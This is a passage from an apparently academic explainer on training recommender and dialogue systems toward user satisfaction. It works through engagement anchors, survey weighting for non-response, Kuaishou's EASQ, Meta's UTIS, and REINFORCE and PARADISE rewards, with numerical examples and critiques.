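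A designer can instead ask people to choose which options they will have later. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, considers people who foresee temptation and limit their options in advance, for example by not keeping crisps in the house. Someone who is never tempted has no reason to do this. Milli shows that an algorithm that ignores temptation cannot recover what people want beforehand from what they later consume, but can do so if people compare whole menus of options. For $n$ items, the number of comparisons needed grows as $n^2\log n$, or as $n\log n$ if an approximate answer is enough. On a video site, a setting that turns off autoplay offers a similar choice, and its use provides information about users' preferences that is missing from their viewing history.

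### Anchoring value on an explicit signal

Another reply to these objections is to assume rationality for only one action instead of all of them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, apply this idea to Twitter's notifications about tweets. They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise. Users can press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assume that nobody does so for one they value. They call this signal the anchor, $A$, and use it to work out what the other behaviours imply about $V$.

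In the simplest version, the anchor depends on another behaviour $X$, such as replying, only through value. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(V=0\mid X)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid X)}{\mathbb{P}(A\mid V=0)}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose users value half of their notifications and press "See less often" on 1% of all notifications. Since they press it only on notifications they do not value, they press it on 2% of those. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, then they do not value 10% of the notifications they reply to, and a notification that gets a reply has a 90% probability of being valued.

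This simple version fails for clicks. People often have to open a tweet before they can tell that they dislike it, so they might press "See less often" on 3% of the notifications they click. The formula would then imply that 150% of clicked notifications were unvalued. Milli and colleagues had this problem with real data. Their simplest model gave most behaviours negative probabilities of value, which they set to zero. They then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, to model how the behaviours were connected. These are some of the probabilities of value they inferred from three days of data on millions of users.

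| Behaviour | No connections between behaviours | Required steps only | Also linking clicks and opens to "See less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column includes only connections that the software enforces, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The last column is the full model, which ranks behaviours sensibly without hand-chosen weights. A platform could use the resulting probability as its objective in place of a weighted sum of engagements. The model also learned that a long visit to the app is better evidence of value when the notification brought the user there than when the user was already in the app.

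The results also depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued half of all notifications, so a click counts against value in the middle column and in favour of it in the last one. They added the extra connections after seeing that the earlier results looked wrong, which makes the plausible final ranking weaker evidence for the method. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter sent at random, and that value explained the difference in behaviour between these and the ones its algorithm chose. They warn that this estimate is rough. An algorithm trained to attract clicks will get more of them than random notifications do, partly for reasons other than value.

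In this model, a reply is strong evidence of value, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that people on the same platform often reply in order to object. The two findings concern different products and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest a weakness in the anchor. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't stop scrolling, may never ask to see less of the content, in which case the model will tend to overestimate the content's value.

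"See less often" is a form of reported dissatisfaction as defined here, so the method uses a small number of reports to interpret a large amount of behaviour. Milli and colleagues propose testing whether the inferred values predict users' survey answers about the content they value, but did not run this test in their study.

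## Predicting reported satisfaction with supervised learning

A designer can train a model on users' reports instead of using them only to interpret behaviour. The designer asks a sample of users about something they have just seen, corrects for some people answering more readily than others, fits a model that predicts the answer for any user and item, and ranks items by the prediction. This is ordinary supervised learning with $M$ as the label. The main obstacle is that users give very few answers.

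### Asking a sample of users

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a one-line questionnaire at the bottom of the video player. Viewers can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" while the video keeps playing. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that "Uncertain" spares people a forced choice when they have no firm opinion. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so everyone who answers has seen enough to judge. However, this rule excludes people who swiped away at once, many of whom were probably dissatisfied.

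For *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta showed their surveys at random, including after videos that the viewer had skipped. They also tested the wording of their question in half-hour interviews with eight people.

The wording of the survey question determines what $M$ measures. TikTok asks viewers whether they liked a video, and the model in *USM* predicts the answer "I don't like it". A separate TikTok survey asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, unlike a dislike button, lets viewers give a reason, such as sexual or hateful content. Other surveys ask whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, or whether they would come back for more like it. Answers to these questions are related but not interchangeable. Bakhshi and colleagues compared users' average answers within types of content and found that intention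 to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest.

Asking more often would produce more answers but interrupt more people. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. Estimating the share of satisfied viewers for a single video to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 answers, which requires about a million views or more. For nearly all videos, the model has to generalize from answers about other videos.

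### Correcting for who answers

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google survey with a similar response rate, about 2%. It reports that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. People who did not answer gave no score, so this comparison must rest on group averages or predicted scores, but the paper does not specify which.

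Their correction is the one that Joachims and colleagues applied to clicks. Let $\hat{p}(x)$ be the estimated probability that someone responds, given the features $x$ of the user, the item and the context. The satisfaction model then minimizes

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{answers}}\frac{1}{\hat{p}(x_i)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,M_i\big)$$

An answer from a group in which one person in 100 responds thus stands for all 100.

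In the earlier example with two videos, the survey showed 73% satisfaction with A instead of the correct 40%, because satisfied viewers answered more often. Dividing the number of answers from each group by its true response rate, 4% for satisfied viewers and 1% for dissatisfied ones, gives $160/0.04=4{,}000$ satisfied viewers and $60/0.01=6{,}000$ dissatisfied ones, or 40% satisfied. But the site cannot calculate these rates without knowing how many of the silent viewers were satisfied, which is what it wanted to find out. It observes only that 220 of 10,000 viewers answered. If its records do not otherwise distinguish satisfied from dissatisfied viewers, every answer gets the same weight, $1/0.022\approx45$, and the weighted result is still 73%.

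The correction works if response rates differ because of something the site records. Suppose 3,000 of A's satisfied viewers follow the performer and 5% of them answer, while 1% of everyone else answers.

| Viewers of A | Number | Answers | Weight | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied followers | 3,000 | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Other satisfied viewers | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dissatisfied viewers | 6,000 | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |

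The site receives the same 160 satisfied and 60 dissatisfied answers as before, but the weights now recover 40%. The condition, with $R$ indicating whether a person responds, is

$$R\perp M\mid X$$

This approach assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those who would give a good rating are as likely to respond as those who would give a bad one. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* describes such assumptions as potentially problematic when fewer than 10% of people respond. The site cannot check the assumption from its own data, which show that 1% of the viewers who do not follow the performer responded, but not whether the satisfied ones among them were more likely to respond. Without assumptions about the viewers who did not respond, the share satisfied with A could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.4%.

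More information has to come from outside the ordinary survey. For example, a company could pay a random sample of users to answer every question, much as the Twitter audit did, and compare their answers with the weighted answers from the ordinary survey.

Christakopoulou and colleagues used a single network with two outputs, one for the rating and one for the probability of a response. Because only one survey in 50 got an answer, they trained the second output on equal numbers of answered and unanswered surveys, then rescaled its predictions to the true rate. They also limited the weights to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates. As with clicks, capping introduces some bias, in this case by giving too little weight to the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer, the cases the method is meant to help. In a live test, measures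 of dissatisfying experiences fell overall, most of all among users who rarely respond, but rose slightly among those who respond most often.

TikTok's results show how hard it is to judge such a correction. The engineers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen disliked video higher than one that was not disliked. Weighting raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. But after they improved the network in other ways, weighting raised it only from 0.7720 to 0.7722. Both comparisons use only people who answered, so neither measures how well the model predicts for people who did not.

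The engineers also applied the weights to the results of a live experiment. Complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% in the raw survey answers and by 3.9% in the weighted ones. The engineers regard this as confirmation that the method works, but the same response model supplied the weights for training and evaluation, so a mistake in it would affect both. *USM* also acknowledges that some users may answer at random, which weighting for non-response cannot fix.

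### Kuaishou's separate pathway for survey answers

Even perfectly weighted survey answers can have little effect on a large ranking model. If the model trains on 10,000 records of behaviour for each survey answer, it learns almost everything from the behaviour. Li, He and colleagues designed a system called EASQ to prevent this by giving the survey answers their own parameters.

The main model first turns the features $x$ of a user and a video into an internal representation, $h=W_0x$. EASQ adds a small side module, $h_{\text{side}}=BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. This technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), needs few parameters. If $W_0$ had 512 rows and 512 columns, it would contain about 262,000 numbers, while a side module of rank 8 would contain about 8,000. Two branches then combine the representations in different ways:

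$$h_{\text{main}}=h+\text{sg}(h_{\text{side}}),\qquad h_{\text{sat}}=\text{sg}(h)+h_{\text{side}}$$

The stop-gradient function $\text{sg}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back through it. This lets both branches use both representations without the behavioural loss changing the side module or the loss for predicting survey answers changing $W_0$.

Each branch passes its input through several small networks and produces a score for the video. The main branch learns a score $\hat{y}$ that orders videos as users' behaviour does. The other branch learns a score $\hat{s}$ from pairs in which a survey answer favours one video, $x^+$, over another, $x^-$:

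$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sat}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat{s}^+-\hat{s}^-\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A third loss carries the survey's preferences over to the main branch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\hat{y}^+}{\hat{s}^+}-\log\frac{\hat{y}^-}{\hat{s}^-}\right]\right),\qquad \beta=0.1$$

The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method of training chatbots on pairs of answers. In ordinary DPO, the denominators come from a frozen copy of the original model, which limits how far the new model moves from it. Kuaishou trains its ranking model continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date. EASQ instead takes the denominators from the current satisfaction branch, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ updates only the main model.

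Suppose the main branch scores the satisfying video at 0.4 and the dissatisfying one at 0.8, while the satisfaction branch scores them at 0.6 and 0.3. The bracket equals $-1.39$ and the loss is 0.765. If training swaps the main branch's two scores, the bracket rises to 0 and the loss falls to 0.693. The loss therefore pushes the main branch towards the order given by the survey. The satisfaction branch affects only the strength of this push, and only slightly when $\beta=0.1$. The loss falls at a rate of about 0.053 per unit increase in the bracket before the swap and 0.050 after it.

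The complete objective adds the three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{sat}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$$

EASQ ranks videos using only $\hat{y}$, which is a behavioural score adjusted with survey answers rather than a prediction of satisfaction. When the engineers increased $\lambda_2$, the ranking improved up to a point and then got worse, even though they judged it against survey answers. They suspect that too much weight on the preference loss weakens what the model learns from behaviour, which suggests that the model needs behavioural data even to predict survey answers.

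The paper does not state whether both videos in a pair come from the same user. At fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days on average. If both videos must come from the same user, most pairs will come from the few people who answer often. If they may come from different users, the model partly learns which users tend to be satisfied, which does not help it choose a video for any of them.

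Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two parts of its service.

| Change against the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

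These are small relative changes. If 800 of every 1,000 answers had been "Satisfied" before, the first result would raise the number to about 807. Li, He and colleagues call the improvements statistically significant but give no margins of error. They also do not weight the answers for non-response, so part of the gain could come from a change in who answered. The results are in the same direction in both parts of the service, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

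The engineers conclude that the survey is reliable because people who tapped "Satisfied" showed more positive behaviour on that video than they usually did, while people who tapped "Dissatisfied" showed less. But they introduced the survey because they considered behaviour a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction. Agreement with behaviour can rule out purely random answers, but it cannot show that the survey is right where the two differ, and the survey can improve the ranking only in those cases. Asking the same people again later, or interviewing some of them, would be a better test.

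### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described a simpler system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts each answer to yes or no and trains its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model to predict the result. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response.

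A user's satisfaction with a video can differ from their interest in its topic. A football fan may find that a clip about their team matches their interests perfectly but is a waste of time, and someone with no interest in plumbing may be very satisfied with the video about the dripping tap. In its post, Meta calls the model's output the probability that a user is satisfied, but by the definitions used here it is the probability that the user reports that the video matches their interests.

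Meta compared the model with the rule it had previously used to infer interests.

| | Earlier rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of true matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Social Media Today reported an improvement from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this compares the old precision with the new accuracy. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points and precision by about 15.

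In both columns, the three measures together imply that about 39% of the videos matched viewers' interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. Accuracy is a poor measure here because such a rule would be useless for recommending anything. Of 1,000 surveyed videos, about 393 would have matched. The earlier rule would have predicted 369 matches, 178 of them correct, and the UTIS model would have predicted 411, 260 of them correct. This is a substantial improvement, although more than a third of the UTIS model's predicted matches are still wrong.

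In a live experiment with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The final ranking uses the UTIS prediction as one of several inputs, giving a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demoting those with a low one.

### Asking users whether they will return

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just seen, and called the answer "retentive relevance". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They also collected 58,872 answers to the question about interests and 76,263 to "Was this video worth your time?"

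They then tested which answers helped predict whether a person would come back the next day. The baseline model already used the person's activity over the past 28 days, their activity that day, and facts about the video. The table gives the AUC, which is here the probability that the model ranks someone who returned above someone who did not.

| Information given to the model | All users | Users with little history |
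|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Intention to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Match with interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant improvement. It helped most with users the platform had little data on, as one would expect, since past behaviour already predicts a lot for regular users.

The test favours this question because it asks people to forecast what the test measures, which is whether they will return. Answers to "worth your time" failed to predict return visits, but they may still have been accurate, since return visits also depend on habit and free time. If a company chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits, it will tend to choose questions about habit and intention over questions about the experience, and so end up with a survey selected to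 measure engagement.

To use the answers in ranking, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicts $\hat{p}$, the probability that a person would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the predictions worse. The prediction changes a video's existing score only at the extremes:

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\hat{p}>0.76\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }0.38\le\hat{p}\le0.76\\[2pt] -b\,(0.38-\hat{p}) & \text{if }\hat{p}<0.38\end{cases}$$

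A video with $\hat{p}=0.8$ gains the fixed amount $a$, one with $\hat{p}=0.5$ keeps its score, and one with $\hat{p}=0.2$ loses $0.18b$. The team set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, but accepted 60% accuracy for demotions. Roughly 40% of demoted videos would therefore be ones the viewer intended to come back for.

In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. The published results do not include how the survey answers changed, so they do not show whether the ranking increased the quantity it was trained to predict. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that neither a next-day test nor a two-week experiment establishes longer-term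 value to users.

### When behaviour supplies most of the prediction

All these systems train on reports, so they count as direct optimization. But there are too few answers for a model to learn from scratch which videos satisfy which people. It needs inputs that already summarize users and videos, and the most informative ones usually come from behaviour. The UTIS model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Bakhshi and colleagues' logistic regression includes predicted engagement probabilities among its features. In EASQ, the satisfaction branch builds on a representation trained on behaviour.

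In the simplest case, the predicted engagements are the only inputs. If $\hat{p}_k$ is the predicted probability of engagement of type $k$, the logistic regression computes

$$\hat{M}=\sigma\Big(c+\sum_k w_k\,\hat{p}_k\Big)$$

Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, ranking videos by $\hat{M}$ gives the same order as ranking them by $\sum_k w_k\hat{p}_k$. This is the engagement ranking formula from the earlier discussion of social media feeds. The survey responses affect the ranking only through the weights.

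If people often reply to posts that they then rate badly, the model will give replies a low or negative weight instead of the high one that a company might choose by hand. But the model cannot distinguish between videos that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a third video, C, has the same predicted clicks, watch time and likes as A but satisfies 80% of its viewers, compared with A's 40%. If videos like A and C are equally common and everyone answers the survey, the model predicts 60% for both. It correctly places B, with 70%, above A, but wrongly places B above C.

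Features of the content, such as its topic or creator, can separate some of these cases. However, Bakhshi and colleagues report that survey answers about returning share little information with any of the usual engagement signals, and offer this as a reason to run the survey. If they are right, the same finding limits how well a model built mainly on those signals can predict the answers. The model has the least information where behaviour is uninformative, which is also where the survey is most useful.

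A model of this kind also has some of the weaknesses of a proxy. An uploader who finds a way to get more likes without pleasing viewers will raise the predicted satisfaction too. New survey answers can correct the weights, but at one answer per 10,000 views the correction may be slow. EASQ's continuous training shortens the delay between an answer and an update, but it doesn't increase the number of answers.

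### Judging a satisfaction model by engagement

Companies also use engagement to decide whether a satisfaction model works. Meta reports that every use of UTIS improved its main measures of retention. Bakhshi and colleagues judged their system by sessions, likes, skips and complaints. TikTok users rarely answer surveys about more than one video, so the engineers could not directly test whether the model ranks videos correctly for each person. Instead, they treated likes, shares, dislikes and reports as the true answers. After deploying the model, TikTok recorded 1.75% fewer reports, 2.57% fewer dislikes and a 2.06% fall in the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate.

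Measures such as reports and dislikes are useful because they cover everyone, including people who never answer a survey. If survey scores rose only because different people were answering, we would have no particular reason to expect reports and dislikes to fall at the same time. Complaints are especially useful because people seldom file them out of habit.

Watch time and return visits are less suitable. In the example with two videos, a model that correctly measures satisfaction recommends B instead of A. Each switch satisfies more people but loses 25 seconds of viewing, so a company that launches only models that increase watch time would reject this one. The published experiments all report that engagement and quality measures improved together, which shows that the goals can coincide. But if companies drop models that reduce engagement, few published successes will involve a conflict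 between the goals. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time is a partial exception because the company accepted fewer views, but it was exchanging one form of engagement for another.

Measuring satisfaction one video at a time also misses effects that build up over time. A viewer may rate each of ten clips "Satisfied" but regret the two hours spent watching them, and a video that seems dull today may introduce someone to a subject they enjoy for years. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their survey measures the value of a single recommendation rather than a session, and suggest surveys about whole sessions as a future objective.

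## Using satisfaction as the reward in reinforcement learning

A model that predicts survey answers scores one video at a time, but a reinforcement learner can optimize a whole sequence. Suppose a restaurant chatbot can either recommend a restaurant immediately or ask about the price range first. An immediate recommendation satisfies 40% of users. The question satisfies nobody by itself, but the recommendation that follows it satisfies 80%. A model trained on ratings of single replies would learn to avoid the question. With a reward of 1 for a satisfied user and a discount factor of 0.9, asking first has an expected return of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, compared with 0.40 for recommending immediately, so a reinforcement learner should learn to ask first.

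### Assigning credit to earlier actions

The learner has to discover this from conversations in which the only reward arrives at the end. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed it. Let $G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots$ be the discounted reward after step $t$, and let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable numbers. The gradient of the expected return, known as the policy gradient, is

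$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[G_0]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make the chosen action more likely, and $G_t$ determines how far to move. The formula requires no model of how users react, only a number that the designer supplies after the conversation.

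In the restaurant example, let the policy have one number for asking and one for guessing, both 0 at first, and convert them to probabilities with a softmax, so that each action has a probability of 50%. The chatbot asks, then recommends a restaurant, and the user is satisfied. The reward of 1 comes one step after the question, so $G_0=0.9$. The gradient of the log-probability is $0.5$ for asking and $-0.5$ for guessing. With a step size of 0.5, the two numbers become

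$$\theta_{\text{ask}}=0.5\times0.9\times0.5=0.225,\qquad\theta_{\text{guess}}=-0.225$$

and the probability of asking rises to $e^{0.225}/(e^{0.225}+e^{-0.225})\approx61\%$. If the user had been dissatisfied, the reward of 0 would have left the policy unchanged.

The same update also gives credit to everything else the chatbot did during the conversation, including a pointless remark about the weather. This error averages out only over many conversations, because the remark will appear in bad ones as often as in good ones. The longer the conversation, the more ratings the learner needs to distinguish useful actions from irrelevant ones. Ratings that are nearly always high add to the noise. If users give 4 out of 5 on average, even a rating of 2 makes the actions before it more likely. Subtracting the average is the usual remedy, and it turns the 2 into $-2$ without changing the expected update.

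A reinforcement learner's choices determine which ratings it receives, whereas a supervised learner's labels stay the same whatever it predicts. A chatbot that almost stops asking questions will get little further evidence about them, even if it stopped because of a few unlucky conversations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes on-policy methods, which improve the policy that generates the data, from off-policy methods, which learn about one policy from data that another generated. Large companies often have to work off-policy, using logs from older systems and weighting each logged action by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $\beta$ is the older one. If the old chatbot asked a particular question in 10% of conversations and the new one would ask it in 40%, each logged instance of the question counts four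 times. As with clicks on low-ranked search results, this works only if the old system sometimes tried the action.

### From satisfaction ratings to a performance formula

Research on spoken dialogue systems addressed the choice of reward early, because telephone services for train times or restaurants have a clear task and a user who can rate the call. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way of combining the many measures that researchers then used to compare such systems. Their formula for the performance of a dialogue is

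$$\text{performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all the measures on the same scale. To calculate $\kappa$, an evaluator gives users a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and checks which details the system and the user got right. If $P(A)$ is the share of details that match the scenario and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by chance, then $\kappa=(P(A)-P(E))/(1-P(E))$.

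Users fill in a satisfaction survey after each dialogue, and a linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict their answers. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 16 users of two train timetable systems. System A confirms each detail with a separate question, while System B includes the confirmation in its next question, such as "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"

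| Average per dialogue | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success ($\kappa$) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so a change of one standard deviation in repairs affects predicted satisfaction almost twice as much as the same change in task success. The regression excludes the number of utterances because it carries nearly the same information as the number of repairs. B scores higher overall despite completing fewer tasks, but with so few users the difference is just short of statistical significance.

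Once they have the weights, developers can predict satisfaction without collecting more ratings, and several groups later used such predictions as a reward. However, the weights describe what correlated with satisfaction in the systems that users tried. A system that never confirmed anything would need very few repairs, and only the $\kappa$ term would lower its predicted satisfaction. Walker and colleagues advise caution about applying a formula to other systems or tasks. Their measure of success also requires knowing what the user wanted, which evaluators know when they assign the scenarios but not when members of the public call. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that developers now use the framework much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it.

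### Task success and satisfaction as dialogue rewards

PARADISE takes its weights from users' ratings, whereas other designers set them by hand. As a dialogue example of a handcrafted reward, Li and colleagues cite a 2016 chatbot by a different group, led by Jiwei Li. Its score for ease of answering fell when a reply was likely to draw a dull response such as "I don't know". Its score for information flow fell when the chatbot repeated itself from one turn to the next. Its score for semantic coherence depended on how well a reply fitted the conversation so far.

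Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced such a list with a single estimate of how satisfying the dialogue was. The chatbot from 2016 made open-ended conversation and theirs looked up restaurants and hotels, so the two sets of results are not comparable. But Ultes and colleagues also trained the same system on the usual reward for completing the task. With $T$ for the number of turns and $q$ for the estimated quality of the interaction on a scale from 1 to 5, the two rewards are

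$$R_{\text{success}}=-T+20\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{task completed}],\qquad R_{\text{quality}}=-T+5\,(q-1)$$

Two of their published dialogues, both successful, show how the rewards differ. In the first, the system repeated its greeting and asked about the price range three times before it found a restaurant. The second had fewer repetitions.

| | Repetitive dialogue | Smoother dialogue |
|---|---|---|
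| Turns | 7 | 6 |
| Estimated quality | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for task success | 13 | 14 |
| Reward for quality | −7 | 9 |

The reward for success is nearly the same for the two, while the reward for quality differs by 16 points. The quality reward is still partly set by hand, since the designers chose to subtract one point for each turn.

The quality labels came from three experts rather than from users, whose own ratings vary a great deal. The experts read 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a bus information service, and at each of the 4,885 turns rated the interaction so far. The researchers used the median of the three ratings. They trained a model to predict these ratings from 16 features of the call, such as how confident the speech recognizer was and how often the system repeated a question. The model was within one point of the experts 89% of the time. None of the features records what the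 caller wanted or received, so the model can be used for other tasks without retraining. Because the labels came from experts, the model's estimate is a proxy by the definitions used here, and training on it is indirect optimization, even though the paper calls the estimate user satisfaction.

Ultes and colleagues tested the rewards on simulated users in six domains, including restaurants, hotels and laptops. They varied how often the system misunderstood what the user said. The figures below are averages of their results over the six domains.

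| Rate of misunderstanding | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Quality, trained on success | Quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 92.5% | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| 15% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 30% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 2.47 | 2.87 |

The system trained on quality got the higher quality score in all 18 combinations of domain and error rate. This is weak evidence of greater satisfaction, because the same model supplied both the reward and the score. The system's success rate was significantly lower in 4 of the combinations. In the worst case, hotels in Cambridge with 15% misunderstandings, it was 66% instead of 79%.

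The researchers attribute the losses to users being unhappy in noisy conditions whether or not the call succeeds. If a failed call rates 2 and a successful but exasperating one rates 3, completing the task adds only 5 points to the quality reward, compared with 20 points under the success reward. Training with the quality reward therefore does less to encourage persistence in difficult calls. The researchers suggest combining success and satisfaction in one reward.

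The stronger test used people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, who talked to the restaurant system by telephone. After each call they said whether they had found everything they were looking for and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers added a third reward based on this satisfaction rating. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the system trained on estimated quality than with the one trained on success, and slightly more satisfied still with the one trained on callers' ratings. These differences are small and come from two training runs per reward. Also, because the callers were carrying out assigned tasks and didn't need a restaurant, they may have minded a wrong recommendation less than a slow conversation.

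Later work improved the estimator. Ultes and Maier, in *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*, again found higher estimated satisfaction at similar success rates in simulation. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) still used experts' labels. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, used neural networks that represent the meaning of the conversation instead of features of each turn, and reported a large improvement in task success. A model of what people said may better detect when the system has misunderstood the request, which could explain why success rose in her study when it had sometimes fallen in the earlier one.

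### A satisfaction reward for a large recommender

A recommender with millions of users cannot ask all of them for ratings, as telephone systems could with paid callers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system at Google in which only about one in several thousand engagements came with a survey answer. The paper does not name the platform, but YouTube fits the description, since Google owns it and, according to Arab News, it promotes videos using a satisfaction measure derived from a large user survey.

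The surveys asked people to rate something they had recently watched or read from one to five stars. Across more than two million responses, people tended to get further through items they rated highly, but satisfaction varied widely among items finished to the same extent. The researchers wanted the ratings in the reward because of this variation.

The policy would learn very little from a reward available for one action in thousands. The researchers therefore added a second output to the network, which predicts the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars. They trained this output on the answers they had, then used it to fill in the missing ones, a procedure called imputation. The output uses the policy network's internal representation of the user and the item, but training it does not change that representation, much like the separate pathway in Kuaishou's system.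 Because most answers were favourable, the researchers gave unfavourable ones three to five times the weight, then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportions. Those proportions describe only the users who answered, so the predictions still contain any non-response bias. The researchers first trained the policy with a reward for engagement alone, and added predicted satisfaction only once the second output had become reliable.

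The final reward is the engagement multiplied by a function of the predicted probability $\hat{p}$ of satisfaction:

$$\text{reward}=\text{engagement}\times h(\hat p),\qquad h(\hat p)=\begin{cases}\hat p & \text{if }\hat p>0.75\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a live test without the cut-off, the system reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The two videos from the first example illustrate a possible reason. If engagement means seconds watched, the rewards are nearly equal, at $60\times0.40=24$ for the clip and $35\times0.70=24.5$ for the repair video. A cut-off of 0.5 would reduce the clip's reward to zero and leave the repair video's at 24.5. With the cut-off of 0.75 the researchers used, both rewards would be zero.

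Above the cut-off, the reward still depends mostly on time. A ten-minute video that satisfies 80% of viewers earns 480, while a 35-second video that satisfies everyone earns 35. The reward therefore measures engagement with the least satisfying part removed, rather than satisfaction itself.

The model predicted survey answers as well from only the user's history and context as it did from only the item, its creator and the time spent. Much of what it learned must therefore be which users tend to be satisfied. If a user rates almost everything highly, nearly every item would pass the cut-off and the reward would again be mostly engagement. Nearly every reward would be zero for a user who is hard to please, so the policy would learn little from that person. Combining both kinds of features gave the best predictions, but the published results do not break down the effect on different users.

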